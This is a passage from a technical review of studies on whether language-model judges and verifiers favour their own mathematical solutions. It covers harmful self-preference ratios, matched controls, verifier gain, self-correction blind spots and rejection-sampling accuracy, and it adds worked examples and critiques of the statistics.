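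Open-ended tasks such as giving advice have no answer key, so researchers need another way to establish which response is better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures self-preference as the judge's score for its own response minus a "gold judgment" of that response's quality, so the measurement is only as accurate as the gold judgment. Mathematics allows a more direct test. When problems have known final answers, the tester can select those where exactly one of the two solutions reaches the known answer, and see which solution the judge chooses. A solution can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, but a wrong final answer reliably shows that the solution is wrong.

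### Overall, legitimate and harmful self-preference

Chen and colleagues define three ratios. Suppose a judge compares its own solutions with one opponent's on n problems and chooses its own on s of them. On R of the problems only the judge's solution is correct, and it chooses its own on r of these. On W problems only the opponent's solution is correct, and it chooses its own on w of these. Then

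self-preference ratio = s / n,

legitimate self-preference ratio = r / (r + w),

harmful self-preference propensity = w / W.

When there are several opponents, the researchers calculate each ratio separately for each opponent and take the unweighted average. They also report judge accuracy, the share of the R + W problems on which the judge chooses the correct solution.

The legitimate ratio is the share of a judge's choices of its own solution that are correct. The harmful ratio is the share of problems where only the other solution is right on which the judge still chooses its own. Both can be high at once because their denominators differ. The invented figures below are for three judges and 500 problems, with R = 180 and W = 20. On the other 300 problems, both solutions are right or both are wrong.

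| Judge | Chooses itself when only it is right (of 180) | Chooses itself when only the opponent is right (of 20) | Chooses itself on the other 300 | Self-preference ratio | Legitimate | Harmful | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 171 | 2 | 100 | 54.6% | 98.8% | 10% | 94.5% |
| Self-favouring | 176 | 16 | 100 | 58.4% | 91.7% | 80% | 90% |
| Always chooses itself | 180 | 20 | 300 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |

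The overall ratio barely separates the careful judge from the self-favouring one. The legitimate ratio is not much better, since a judge that never reads the solutions scores 90% on it just by being the stronger solver. Only the harmful ratio differs greatly between the two judges, and it is based on just 20 of the 500 problems.

### Results on MATH500

Chen and colleagues tested 11 judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters on the 500 problems of MATH500. Five were Qwen2.5 models, four were Llama 3 models and two were Gemma 2 models. The seven opponents ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Each judge compared its own solution with each opponent's in both orders, and the researchers combined the two verdicts by the rule described in the section on order. The prompt did not name the solvers. The judge had to pick the answer of better quality or declare a tie, replying with a single letter and without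 reasoning first. A verifier told to check correctness might behave differently.

Judge accuracy rose with solving accuracy (r = 0.795), from 52.0% for Llama-3.2-3B to 92.4% for Qwen2.5-72B. Chen and colleagues conclude that better solvers are generally better judges. But the design produces part of this correlation, because one of the two solutions always belongs to the judge. A judge that always picks its own solution is right whenever that solution is correct, so its judge accuracy rises with its solving ability even if it checks nothing. Having each judge compare two other models' solutions would remove this effect. In Kong and colleagues' proof-grading tests, proving ability was only weakly linked to overall verification.

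Qwen2.5-72B chose its own solution in 55% of all comparisons. The legitimate share of its self-preference was 96.57% according to the paper's text and 97.3% according to the full results. But when its own solution was wrong and the opponent's was right, it chose its own 86% of the time on average.

The 86% figure is less reliable than it looks. It averages 100% against five opponents, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small, with equal weight for each. The published ratios limit how many problems each percentage can be based on. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own solution over Gemma-2-2B's on 363 problems. Where exactly one solution was correct, 99.3% of these choices were legitimate, which leaves at most two harmful ones. The 100% against Gemma-2-2B therefore comes from one or two problems. The 53.3% against GPT-4o must come from at least 15, because no smaller number can produce that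 percentage.

The results for Phi-3.5 contradict each other. Qwen2.5-72B has a legitimate ratio of 100% against this opponent, which means it made no harmful choices, but its harmful ratio is also 100%. Leaving out Phi-3.5 lowers the average from 86% to 84%.

Chen and colleagues also found that stronger solvers tended to have higher harmful ratios, which they interpret as overconfidence. The pattern differs between model families. All four Llama judges had ratios between 29.5% and 39.4%, including Llama-3.3-70B at 34.3%, while the Qwen and Gemma judges ranged from 56.5% to 86.2%.

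### Replacing the judge's wrong solution with another model's

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that the harmful ratio does not separate self-preference from inability. By definition, it covers only problems that the judge got wrong. A judge that wrongly answers {1, 6} to √(x+3) = x − 3 will probably choose that answer again in a comparison, whichever model wrote it.

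Their control keeps the problem and the correct solution but replaces the judge's wrong solution with a wrong one from another model. The judge then has no solution of its own to favour, while the problem is just as hard for it. For each problem x, the researchers calculate

Δ(x) = s(own wrong solution) − s(other model's wrong solution),

where s is the probability that the judge gives to a vote for the wrong solution over the correct one, averaged over both orders. If several other models also failed the problem, they average s over those models' solutions. They then average Δ over all the problems and use a paired t-test to check whether the result is above zero. A judge that is merely bad at these problems should have an average near zero.

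The table gives their MATH500 results for the same 11 judges. The column for another model's wrong solution is the own-solution figure minus the difference.

| Judge | Vote for own wrong solution | Vote for another model's wrong solution | Difference, in points | Examples | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.1% | 49.6% | −1.5 | 71 | 0.884 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% | 40.3% | +9.4 | 29 | 0.051 |
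| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.7% | 38.5% | −2.8 | 28 | 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.1% | 36.7% | +12.4 | 24 | 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 | 0.0004 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 | 144 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 | 129 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.3% | 30.4% | −2.1 | 73 | 0.788 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 | 0.820 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.8% | 42.4% | −1.6 | 106 | 0.768 |
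| Gemma-2-27B | 42.7% | 41.3% | +1.4 | 99 | 0.320 |

Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong solutions an average vote of 54.1%, compared with 34.1% for other models' wrong solutions to the same problems. The judge's weakness on these problems does not explain the 20.0-point difference. The other 34.1 points, or 63% of the average vote for its own solutions, would have appeared without any self-preference.

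Roytburg and colleagues report that the control reduced measured self-preference on MATH500 by 98.76% on average. They averaged the judges' percentage reductions, which exceed 100% whenever the difference becomes negative. For instance, the reduction of 117.8% for Llama-3.3-70B offsets the 63.0% for Qwen2.5-72B. Averaging the differences themselves gives a similar result, a fall from 39.4 to 2.0 percentage points. The researchers write that 5 of the 11 judges ended at or below zero, but their table, like the one above, shows 7.

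The remaining preference is confined to the Qwen family. The differences for Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B are individually statistically significant, but only the 72B difference would remain significant after a standard correction for 11 tests. The 72B difference is based on 20 examples, and its p-value implies a standard error of about 5 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 30 points. The difference was positive against all six opponents for which the researchers had examples. Neither the Llama nor the Gemma judges show a reliable preference for their own wrong solutions on MATH500.

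The rate at which Qwen judges vote for other models' wrong solutions falls steadily with model size, from 49.6% to 34.1%, but the rate for their own wrong solutions does not. The larger models seem better at rejecting other models' errors but not their own. The comparison is rough because each judge failed a different set of problems.

Results on one subject do not carry over to another. Llama-3.3-70B had no difference on MATH500, but on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU it had a difference of 23.3 points, the largest of the 11 judges.

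### Why 86% and 54.1% measure different things

Both figures describe how Qwen2.5-72B treats its own wrong solutions on MATH500, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the control lowered its bias from 86% to 20%. Chen and colleagues count final verdicts, while Roytburg and colleagues average vote probabilities. Suppose a judge compares its own wrong solution with a correct one and assigns these probabilities:

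| Order | Own solution | Tie | Other solution | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own solution first | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | Own solution |
| Own solution second | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Tie |

Chen and colleagues count a solution that wins in one order and ties in the other as the winner, so this pair adds one full harmful choice, even though the average probability that the judge votes for its own solution is only 0.425. A judge that moderately favours its own solutions can therefore have a very high harmful ratio.

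The weighting of opponents also differs. Roytburg and colleagues' separate results for six opponents range from 21.2% against Mistral-Small to 99.6% against Mistral-7B. Their unweighted average is about 65%, so the weighting accounts for some of the gap between 54.1% and 86%.

The comparisons with Mistral-7B also show that a raw rate can greatly overstate self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong solutions over Mistral-7B's correct ones 99.6% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong solutions 94.7% of the time, so only 4.9 percentage points depend on whose solution it was.

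### What the replacement solutions do not match

The control matches solutions only on whether they are wrong, and two wrong solutions can differ in other ways that affect the result. If the other model also answers {1, 6} to the running example, the judge may accept that model's solution because it agrees with the judge's own answer. The subtraction then removes the effect of this agreement. That is appropriate for testing whether a judge favours text because the judge wrote it, but a developer who wants to know how often the judge will accept its own wrong solutions needs the figure before subtraction.

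The other model could instead make a cruder mistake, such as an arithmetic slip that leads to x = 7. The judge might reject that solution and still accept {1, 6}, which would produce a positive difference even if authorship has no effect. This could inflate the result for Qwen2.5-72B in particular. It was the best solver among the judges, so many of the replacement solutions probably came from weaker models.

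Roytburg and colleagues checked whether the models that supplied replacement solutions were about as capable as the judges. Across their experiments, the two groups' win rates had a correlation of 0.85. The researchers also tested whether a judge's preference for its model family was hiding self-preference. Leaving out replacements from the judge's own family raised the average difference only from 2.0 to 2.3 points. These checks address overall ability and family, but not how convincing the errors are. A tighter test would use replacements with the same wrong final answer as the judge's solution. Rewording the judge's solution while keeping its error would then show how much of any remaining difference comes from style.

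### Reasoning before the verdict

The two papers disagree on whether a judge should reason before it gives its verdict. Chen and colleagues compared the single-letter verdicts with verdicts that followed a short written analysis, usually of 100 to 240 tokens. They also tested versions of the judges trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length. These versions wrote roughly 800 to 1,500 tokens. The table gives the harmful ratios from that experiment and then the differences that Roytburg and colleagues measured with their control.

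| Judge | Harmful ratio, no reasoning | Harmful ratio, short reasoning | Harmful ratio, R1-trained version | Controlled difference, no reasoning | Controlled difference, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 22.8% | 15.3% | −4.7 | −7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% | −3.8 | +4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% | +9.4 | +18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5% | 27.0% | 24.0% | −2.8 | +18.4 |
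| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% | +12.4 | +8.3 |

Short reasoning lowered the harmful ratio for all five judges, and the R1-trained versions had the lowest ratios. The R1 result is harder to interpret because those versions are different models, which judged their own solutions and failed different problems. With the control, reasoning had inconsistent effects. It doubled the difference for Qwen2.5-7B, raised it from below zero to 18.4 points for Qwen2.5-14B, and lowered it for Qwen2.5-32B.

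Both findings could be true of the same judge. If reasoning helps it reject wrong solutions by any model, its harmful ratio falls, but it may still favor its own wrong solutions over other models' by the same margin or a wider one. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are consistent with this. With reasoning, its vote for other models' wrong solutions fell from 40.3% to 27.7%, while its vote for its own fell only from 49.7% to 46.6%. This may be because the judge solves the problem again when it reasons, repeats its earlier mistake, and finds that its own solution matches.

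This does not fully reconcile the papers. In Roytburg and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-14B's vote for its own wrong solutions rose from 35.7% without reasoning to 45.9% with it, while the harmful ratio in the earlier experiment fell by more than half. The examples may explain the difference, since Roytburg and colleagues had 28 for this judge without reasoning and 122 with it. Running both prompts on the same problems, with the same replacement solutions, would give a proper comparison. So far, the evidence supports the claim that reasoning leads to fewer wrong choices on these problems, but not that it removes self-preference.

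### Favouritism towards a model's family in proof grading

The QEDBench study looked for a related bias in judges that score one proof at a time. Gonzalez and colleagues fitted a regression to the judges' scores, which run from 0 to 1:

judge's score = judge's baseline + a × experts' score + b × same family + proof effect + error.

"Same family" is 1 if the judge and solver belong to the same model family and 0 otherwise, so b estimates the extra credit a judge gives its own family. The judge's baseline accounts for general leniency, and the experts' score accounts for the quality of the proof. The proof effect captures whatever makes all judges score a proof higher or lower than expected, such as its difficulty or layout.

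| Family | Estimated effect b | p |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +0.033 | below 0.0001 |
| Claude | −0.002 | 0.65 |
| GPT | −0.009 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek | −0.014 | 0.009 |

Gonzalez and colleagues call these effects negligible, and they are small next to the leniency described earlier. But the regression mostly tests whether judges favour models from their own family. The Claude result, for instance, comes from Claude Opus 4.5 judging proofs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3.0 Pro was the only model that judged its own proofs, and the only judge with a positive effect. With a single such judge, the regression can't show whether self-preference or some other feature of Gemini is responsible.

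An average over all proofs can also hide a bias that affects only the wrong ones. The experts passed 86.4% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs, and a judge has little room to overrate those. In the extreme case where all the extra credit went to the 13.6% that failed, those proofs would gain about 0.24 points each, enough to raise a score from 0.5 to nearly 0.75. Nothing in the published results indicates that this happened, but a separate estimate for failed proofs would show whether it did.

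*Beyond Gold Standards* (Zhang, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) also reports no evidence of bias between model families, but its judges rated translations of mathematical statements into formal language, which is a different task from checking a solution.

### Newer judges

Both MATH500 experiments used judges from 2024, so their results may not hold for current models. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, many of them newer, on 100 general tasks such as writing and explaining. They had GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every response from 0 to 10, and kept pairs whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25. They showed each pair to the judge in both orders and measured how often it chose its own response both times over a similarly scored one. They then subtracted how often it chose a designated response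 both times when both responses came from other models.

Eight judges favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses, and three showed no clear preference.

| Judge | Chose its own response | Chose the designated response from another model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 | 50.4% | 41.5% | +9.0 points |
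| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Self-preference can change a great deal between versions from the same developer, as it did between the two DeepSeek models. The baseline only partly removes general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues say that it removes these too. A judge that likes detailed answers and writes more detailed answers than most models do will choose its own responses more often than the baseline predicts, even if it would like the same answers just as much from another model. A judge that prefers a style it rarely writes in will appear biased against itself. Comparing each judge with other judges on the same pairs would help separate self-preference from a general preference for a style.

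These results don't show how newer judges treat wrong mathematics, because no pair in the study had a known right and wrong answer. Repeating Roytburg and colleagues' control on newer models would require harder problems than MATH500 contains, because it uses only problems that the judge fails and the opponent solves. The result for Qwen2.5-72B implies that Δ varies between examples with a standard deviation of about 22 points. At that spread, estimating the average to within 5 points would take about 75 usable problems. If the judge solves 90% of the test set, the set would need at least 750 problems, and more if the opponent also fails some of the problems the judge fails.

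## Testing how well a model checks its own work and that of similar models

In many systems, one model solves the problem and a verifier accepts or rejects that solution without comparing it with another. The verifier may be the solver itself, a related model or an unrelated one. If a model is too lenient with its own solutions, it will accept too many wrong ones, reject fewer correct ones, or both.

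### What a verifier adds to a solver

Lu and colleagues use verifier gain to predict how much rejection sampling will help. In rejection sampling, a solver keeps producing solutions to a problem until the verifier accepts one. Verifier gain is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the solver's accuracy.

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, the verifier accepts 54 correct and 16 wrong. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is 54/70, or 77.1%, a gain of 17.1 percentage points over the solver's 60%. If the verifier instead accepts 70% of the wrong solutions, it accepts 28 of them, and the share falls to 54/82, or 65.9%, a gain of only 5.9 points.

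The gain also depends on the solver, even when the verifier's error rates stay the same. Throughout the table, the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions.

| Solver accuracy | Gain if the verifier accepts 40% of wrong solutions | Gain if it accepts 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19.1 points | 5.5 points |
| 60% | 17.1 points | 5.9 points |
| 90% | 5.3 points | 2.0 points |

A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points, so a small gain does not by itself indicate a biased verifier.

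Lu and colleagues tested the measure by running rejection sampling on all 144 pairings of 12 models, with up to ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain correlated with the actual improvement, more strongly with ten attempts than with three. This supports using verifier gain to rank pairings, but it can overstate the improvement when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the solver above is always right on half of the problems and right 20% of the time on the other half. With a 40% false acceptance rate, resampling until the verifier accepts a solution yields correct solutions to all of the easy problems but only 36% of the hard ones. Overall accuracy is then 68%, an improvement of 8 points rather than the 17.1 given by the formula. The two differ because the formula pools all accepted solutions, most of which come from easy problems, whereas rejection sampling ends with one solution per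 problem.

### Self, same-family and cross-family checking

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Sixteen were base models, which have had only their initial training on text, and 21 were post-trained to follow instructions or to reason. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill lines.

Only some of the nine datasets are mathematical. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and the AIME set covers competition papers from 1983 to 2025. Three synthetic sets contain matrix multiplications, Sudoku grids and 3SAT puzzles, respectively. Solving a 3SAT puzzle means finding true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. The other four sets test knowledge of science, social science and everyday life. Most of the results are averages over all nine sets, so they do not measure mathematical checking alone.

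Each verifier marked one solution at a time with the teacher-and-student prompt described earlier, which did not name the solver. The researchers averaged the results separately for models checking themselves, other models in their family, and models in other families. They counted the base and post-trained versions of a line as separate families. The main results use only the 21 post-trained models, but some of these are still related across families because the DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. If shared ancestry makes a verifier more lenient, the study understates the advantage of an unrelated verifier.

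Better solvers were more accurate verifiers in all three settings. However, they had higher false acceptance rates than weaker solvers when checking their own or their family's solutions, and slightly lower rates when checking other families' solutions. Self-checking produced the smallest gains and cross-family checking the largest. Better solvers gained no more from self-checking than weaker ones did. Larger models rejected fewer correct solutions, but their false acceptance rates followed no consistent trend and often rose with size.

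Mathematics was among the subjects where verification helped most. Verification produced larger gains on GSM8K, AIME, Sudoku and 3SAT than on the knowledge tests in every setting. Solutions in these areas are often easier to check than to find. For example, substituting 1 and 6 into √(x+3) = x − 3 shows that 1 is a false root, without any factoring. Checking the answer to a factual question, however, takes the same knowledge as giving it.

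### Differences in problem difficulty

Lu and colleagues did not match the problems for difficulty, so Roytburg and colleagues' objection to such comparisons applies here too. A model's own errors are all on problems it failed, while many of the other models' errors are on problems it can solve. This difference could produce much of the pattern without any favouritism.

Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong solutions to problems it can solve and 80% of wrong solutions to problems it can't, regardless of who wrote them. Its own errors all fall in the second group, so it accepts 80% of them. If another solver's errors are split evenly between the two groups, it accepts 50% of those. This 30-point gap comes entirely from ability, and it widens as the verifier improves, because a stronger model can solve more of the problems that others fail. That would produce the trends that Lu and colleagues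 found, with false acceptance rising for the verifier's own solutions and falling for those of other families.

The comparison of gains has a related problem. A strong model has little room to improve when it checks its own solutions, whereas solvers from other families are weaker on average and have more room to improve.

Roytburg and colleagues' control would also work here if the verifier marked its own wrong solution and another model's separately.

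The nearest equivalent so far comes from outside mathematics. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models judge their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. The regression adjusted for how lenient each verifier was overall and how easily each model's errors were accepted overall. For all six verifiers, the odds of accepting an error were still 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the error was their own. An odds ratio of 2.32 would raise a 50% acceptance rate to 70%. However, the adjustments do not remove the effect of a verifier being unable to answer the question itself, because each verifier had failed every question in its own set but might be able to answer some of those that the others failed.

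### Similar solutions and shared errors

Lu and colleagues also tested whether verifiers are more lenient towards solvers that resemble them. They converted each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and averaged the similarity between the two models' embeddings over all problems. The analysis covered 24 same-family and 108 cross-family pairings. In both groups, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from solvers whose output was more similar to their own. In cross-family pairings, the gain also fell significantly as similarity rose.

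They repeated the analysis with a second measure, the probability that the verifier assigns to the solver's text. Higher probability was again associated with more false acceptance. As this probability increased, the gain again fell across families but rose very slightly within families.

This is evidence for choosing a verifier whose solutions look different from the solver's, but it does not show why similarity matters, because embeddings reflect wording, method and final answer together. If two models both give {1, 6} for the running example, their solutions will look alike partly because they made the same mistake.

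Models from different developers may still make correlated errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy verifiers, reports that nine frontier judges are equivalent to only about two independent votes. If the errors of n judges all have the same correlation ρ, the usual formula gives n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) effective votes, so nine judges are equivalent to two independent votes when ρ is about 0.44.

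*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared models' reviews of their own output with reviews by other models. The errors that other models reported were only slightly more likely to be real, at 28% (771 of 2,759) compared with 25% for self-review (374 of 1,480). These figures are not enough to calculate a false acceptance rate for either kind of review, because they do not include the errors that reviewers missed.

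### The effect of reasoning training

Lu and colleagues compared base and post-trained models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 lines. Post-training included reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Post-training raised solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. The post-trained models rejected fewer of their own correct solutions but accepted more of their own wrong ones, and they gained less from checking their own work. They, and especially the Qwen3 models, became more useful for checking solutions from other model families.

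Training also changes which problems a model fails. If the trained model solves the easier ones, its remaining errors are on harder problems, where any verifier would probably miss more errors. Having the base and trained models check the same set of wrong solutions would show whether training itself makes the verifier more lenient.

### Models checking their own proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest set of human verdicts on model-written proofs. Thirteen experts with experience at or near the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad marked 5,062 proofs of 1,010 competition problems as correct or incorrect. When two experts marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. The researchers also had models mark proofs from a test set of 292. The table gives the share of each model's verdicts that matched the experts', with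 its accuracy on its own proofs in bold.

| Author of the proofs | Gemini 2.5 Pro as verifier | o4-mini as verifier | o3 as verifier | Qwen3-235B as verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **79.4%** | 86.9% | 85.9% | 80.0% |
| o4-mini | 87.1% | **81.3%** | 84.8% | 81.9% |
| o3 | 91.6% | 83.1% | **76.9%** | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.6% | 84.1% | 87.8% | **84.4%** |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 were each least accurate on their own proofs, while Qwen3-235B was most accurate on its own. The evidence is strongest for o3, which did 8 to 11 points worse on its own proofs than on any other model's. The differences for o4-mini are small enough to be chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as badly on Qwen3-235B's proofs as on its own. The published 95% intervals are mostly plus or minus 4 to 5 points. Intervals that narrow would require about 250 independent verdicts for each pairing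 of checker and proof writer, but no model wrote nearly that many of the 292 proofs. The intervals were therefore probably calculated by treating repeated verdicts on the same proof as independent, which would make them too narrow.

All four verifiers marked the same proofs, so comparing them within a row of the table partly controls for difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 were each the least accurate of the four on their own proofs, though sometimes by less than a point. General difficulty cannot explain this, but the problems may have been especially hard for the model that wrote the proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise their own mistakes, but accuracy alone does not establish that, because a model that wrongly rejected its own correct proofs would also be less accurate.

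In Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues give separate error rates for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 marking the steps of one another's Olympiad solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. This gap and its weakness at catching its own errors, noted earlier, suggest that it is more lenient towards its own work.

But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of wrong steps in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions, even though GPT-5 had not written them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors may be hard to find. The three models attempted the same problems, so different problem sets are unlikely to be the main cause, but the models made different errors. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted almost everything, so any preference would be hard to detect.

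Pandit and colleagues also found that all three models usually judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had solved correctly, and took this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But even a verifier that accepts every step is right exactly as often as the solver was, so any useful ability to detect errors makes it right more often.

### The same error in the model's own turn

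A model may fail to correct an error in its own output even when it can correct the same error elsewhere. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by placing identical wrong text either in the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model answered with a new reply. The score was the share of cases in which the model then reached the right answer.

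The blind spot is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score for errors in its own reply to its score for errors in the user's message. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 65.5% of errors in GSM8K solutions when they were in its own reply and from 97.4% when they were in the user's message. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.655/0.974, or 33%.

Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The table shows average scores on the three test sets.

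| Position of the error | Trivial questions | GSM8K solutions with inserted errors | Competition-level solutions with models' real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Models with reasoning training had little or no blind spot to begin with.

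This design controls for difficulty better than the others because both conditions use the same problem and the same error. It does not measure a model's preference for its own writing, because the wrong text came from other sources. For example, GPT-4.1 inserted the GSM8K errors. The conditions also differ in both the speaker's role and the point at which the model starts its reply, so Tsui limits the conclusion to the text's role in the conversation.

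The result therefore can't explain the false acceptances in Lu and colleagues' study, which presented every solution in a new request as a student's answer. But it suggests that developers who want a model to check its own solution should present it the same way instead of having the model continue from it.

Most of the test errors also did not come from the model being tested. When Tsui showed three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters their own real mathematical errors in a user's message, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 9.9% of cases. Moving an error into a user's message rarely helps when the model cannot solve the problem or keeps making the same mistake.

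### Three explanations for accepting one's own errors

A model that checks its own wrong solution might accept it because it favours its own text, because it repeats the mistake that produced the solution, or because it already removed the errors it can find when it solved the problem. Published results on mathematics do not distinguish between these explanations, but further experiments could.

If the verifier favours its own wording, it should accept fewer of its own wrong solutions after another model rewords them, and more of other solvers' wrong solutions after the tester rewrites them in the verifier's style. If rewording makes no difference, a preference for familiar phrasing can't be the cause of any bias toward its own solutions, although the verifier might still prefer a familiar method.

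If the verifier repeats its mistake instead, it should accept any solution that shares its wrong answer, whoever wrote it, and tend to reject other wrong answers. Having the verifier solve the problem again without seeing any solution shows how often it repeats the mistake. When Jin and colleagues had models answer their medical questions again with the original wrong answer hidden, the models gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases.

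The remaining explanation is that a solver that checks its work as it goes leaves few errors for a second check to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models also gained least from checking their own solutions. But the four families also differ in solving ability, and a solution that contains "wait" has not necessarily been corrected.

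A better test would have one model solve the same problems with its reasoning mode on and off. The same verifier would mark both sets of solutions, and the tester would compare false acceptance rates on problems the model failed in both modes. If earlier checking is the cause, the verifier should accept more of the wrong solutions written with reasoning on. An unrelated verifier would also mark both sets, to show whether those errors are harder to catch for verifiers in general or only for the model that made them.

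More than one explanation may apply to the same model. A model that checks its work while solving removes careless slips, so its remaining errors are more likely to be ones it repeats. To see whether authorship still matters, the tester could group wrong solutions by how often the verifier reaches the same wrong answer, then compare how the verifier judges its own solutions and other models' solutions within each group.

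### Training a model to check itself

Training models to check answers improves their checking, while ordinary training on problem solving does not reliably do so. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to judge their own answers. At each step, a model attempted a batch of problems, and a program labelled its answers right or wrong by comparing them with known answers. The model then judged a selection of these answers, half of them right and half wrong, and earned a reward for each correct verdict. A model that accepted every answer would therefore earn only half the available reward.

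The researchers compared this with ordinary training, which rewards correct solutions. Afterwards, they had the models judge solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Verdicts correct before training | After training to solve | After training to check itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

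Self-verification training helped all three models, though at 7 billion parameters solver training helped almost as much. The models trained only on checking also solved problems about as well as those trained on solving, averaging 38.4% against 38.9% at the largest size, with about a quarter as much text.

The table measures accuracy on another model's solutions, so it does not show whether training reduced any special leniency towards the model's own work. Running the matched control before and after training would show whether it did.

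Training can also reduce the blind spot in self-correction. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that includes corrections, and the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On GSM8K, the model's recovery rate rose from 1.9% to 36.3% for errors in its own reply, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% for errors in the user's message. That fall also makes the blind spot smaller, so the two recovery rates are more informative than the blind spot alone.

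## Choosing among candidate solutions with a biased verifier

A solver may fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on another, so developers often sample several candidate solutions and use a verifier to pick one. A bias that rarely changes the verdict on a single solution can then determine which solution the user receives. The harm from this bias depends on the selection procedure and the number of candidates.

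### Resampling until the verifier accepts

This is the rejection sampling described earlier: the solver keeps writing solutions until the verifier accepts one, up to a limit of N attempts.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that a procedure of this kind returns a correct solution. Let p be the solver's accuracy, a = p·TPR the chance that an attempt is correct and the verifier accepts it, and s = a + (1 − p)·FPR the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt at all. If a run with no accepted solution counts as a failure, the chance of success is

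(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the success rate approaches a/s, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Lu and colleagues calculate verifier gain from this share. In the earlier example, the solver is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. Success is then 54% with one attempt, 70% with two and 77% with ten, and further attempts add almost nothing. If formal wording leads the verifier to accept 55% of wrong solutions, the limit drops to 71%.

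Leniency, style bias and favouritism towards the solver can all lower this ceiling. Position bias cannot, because the verifier never compares two solutions.

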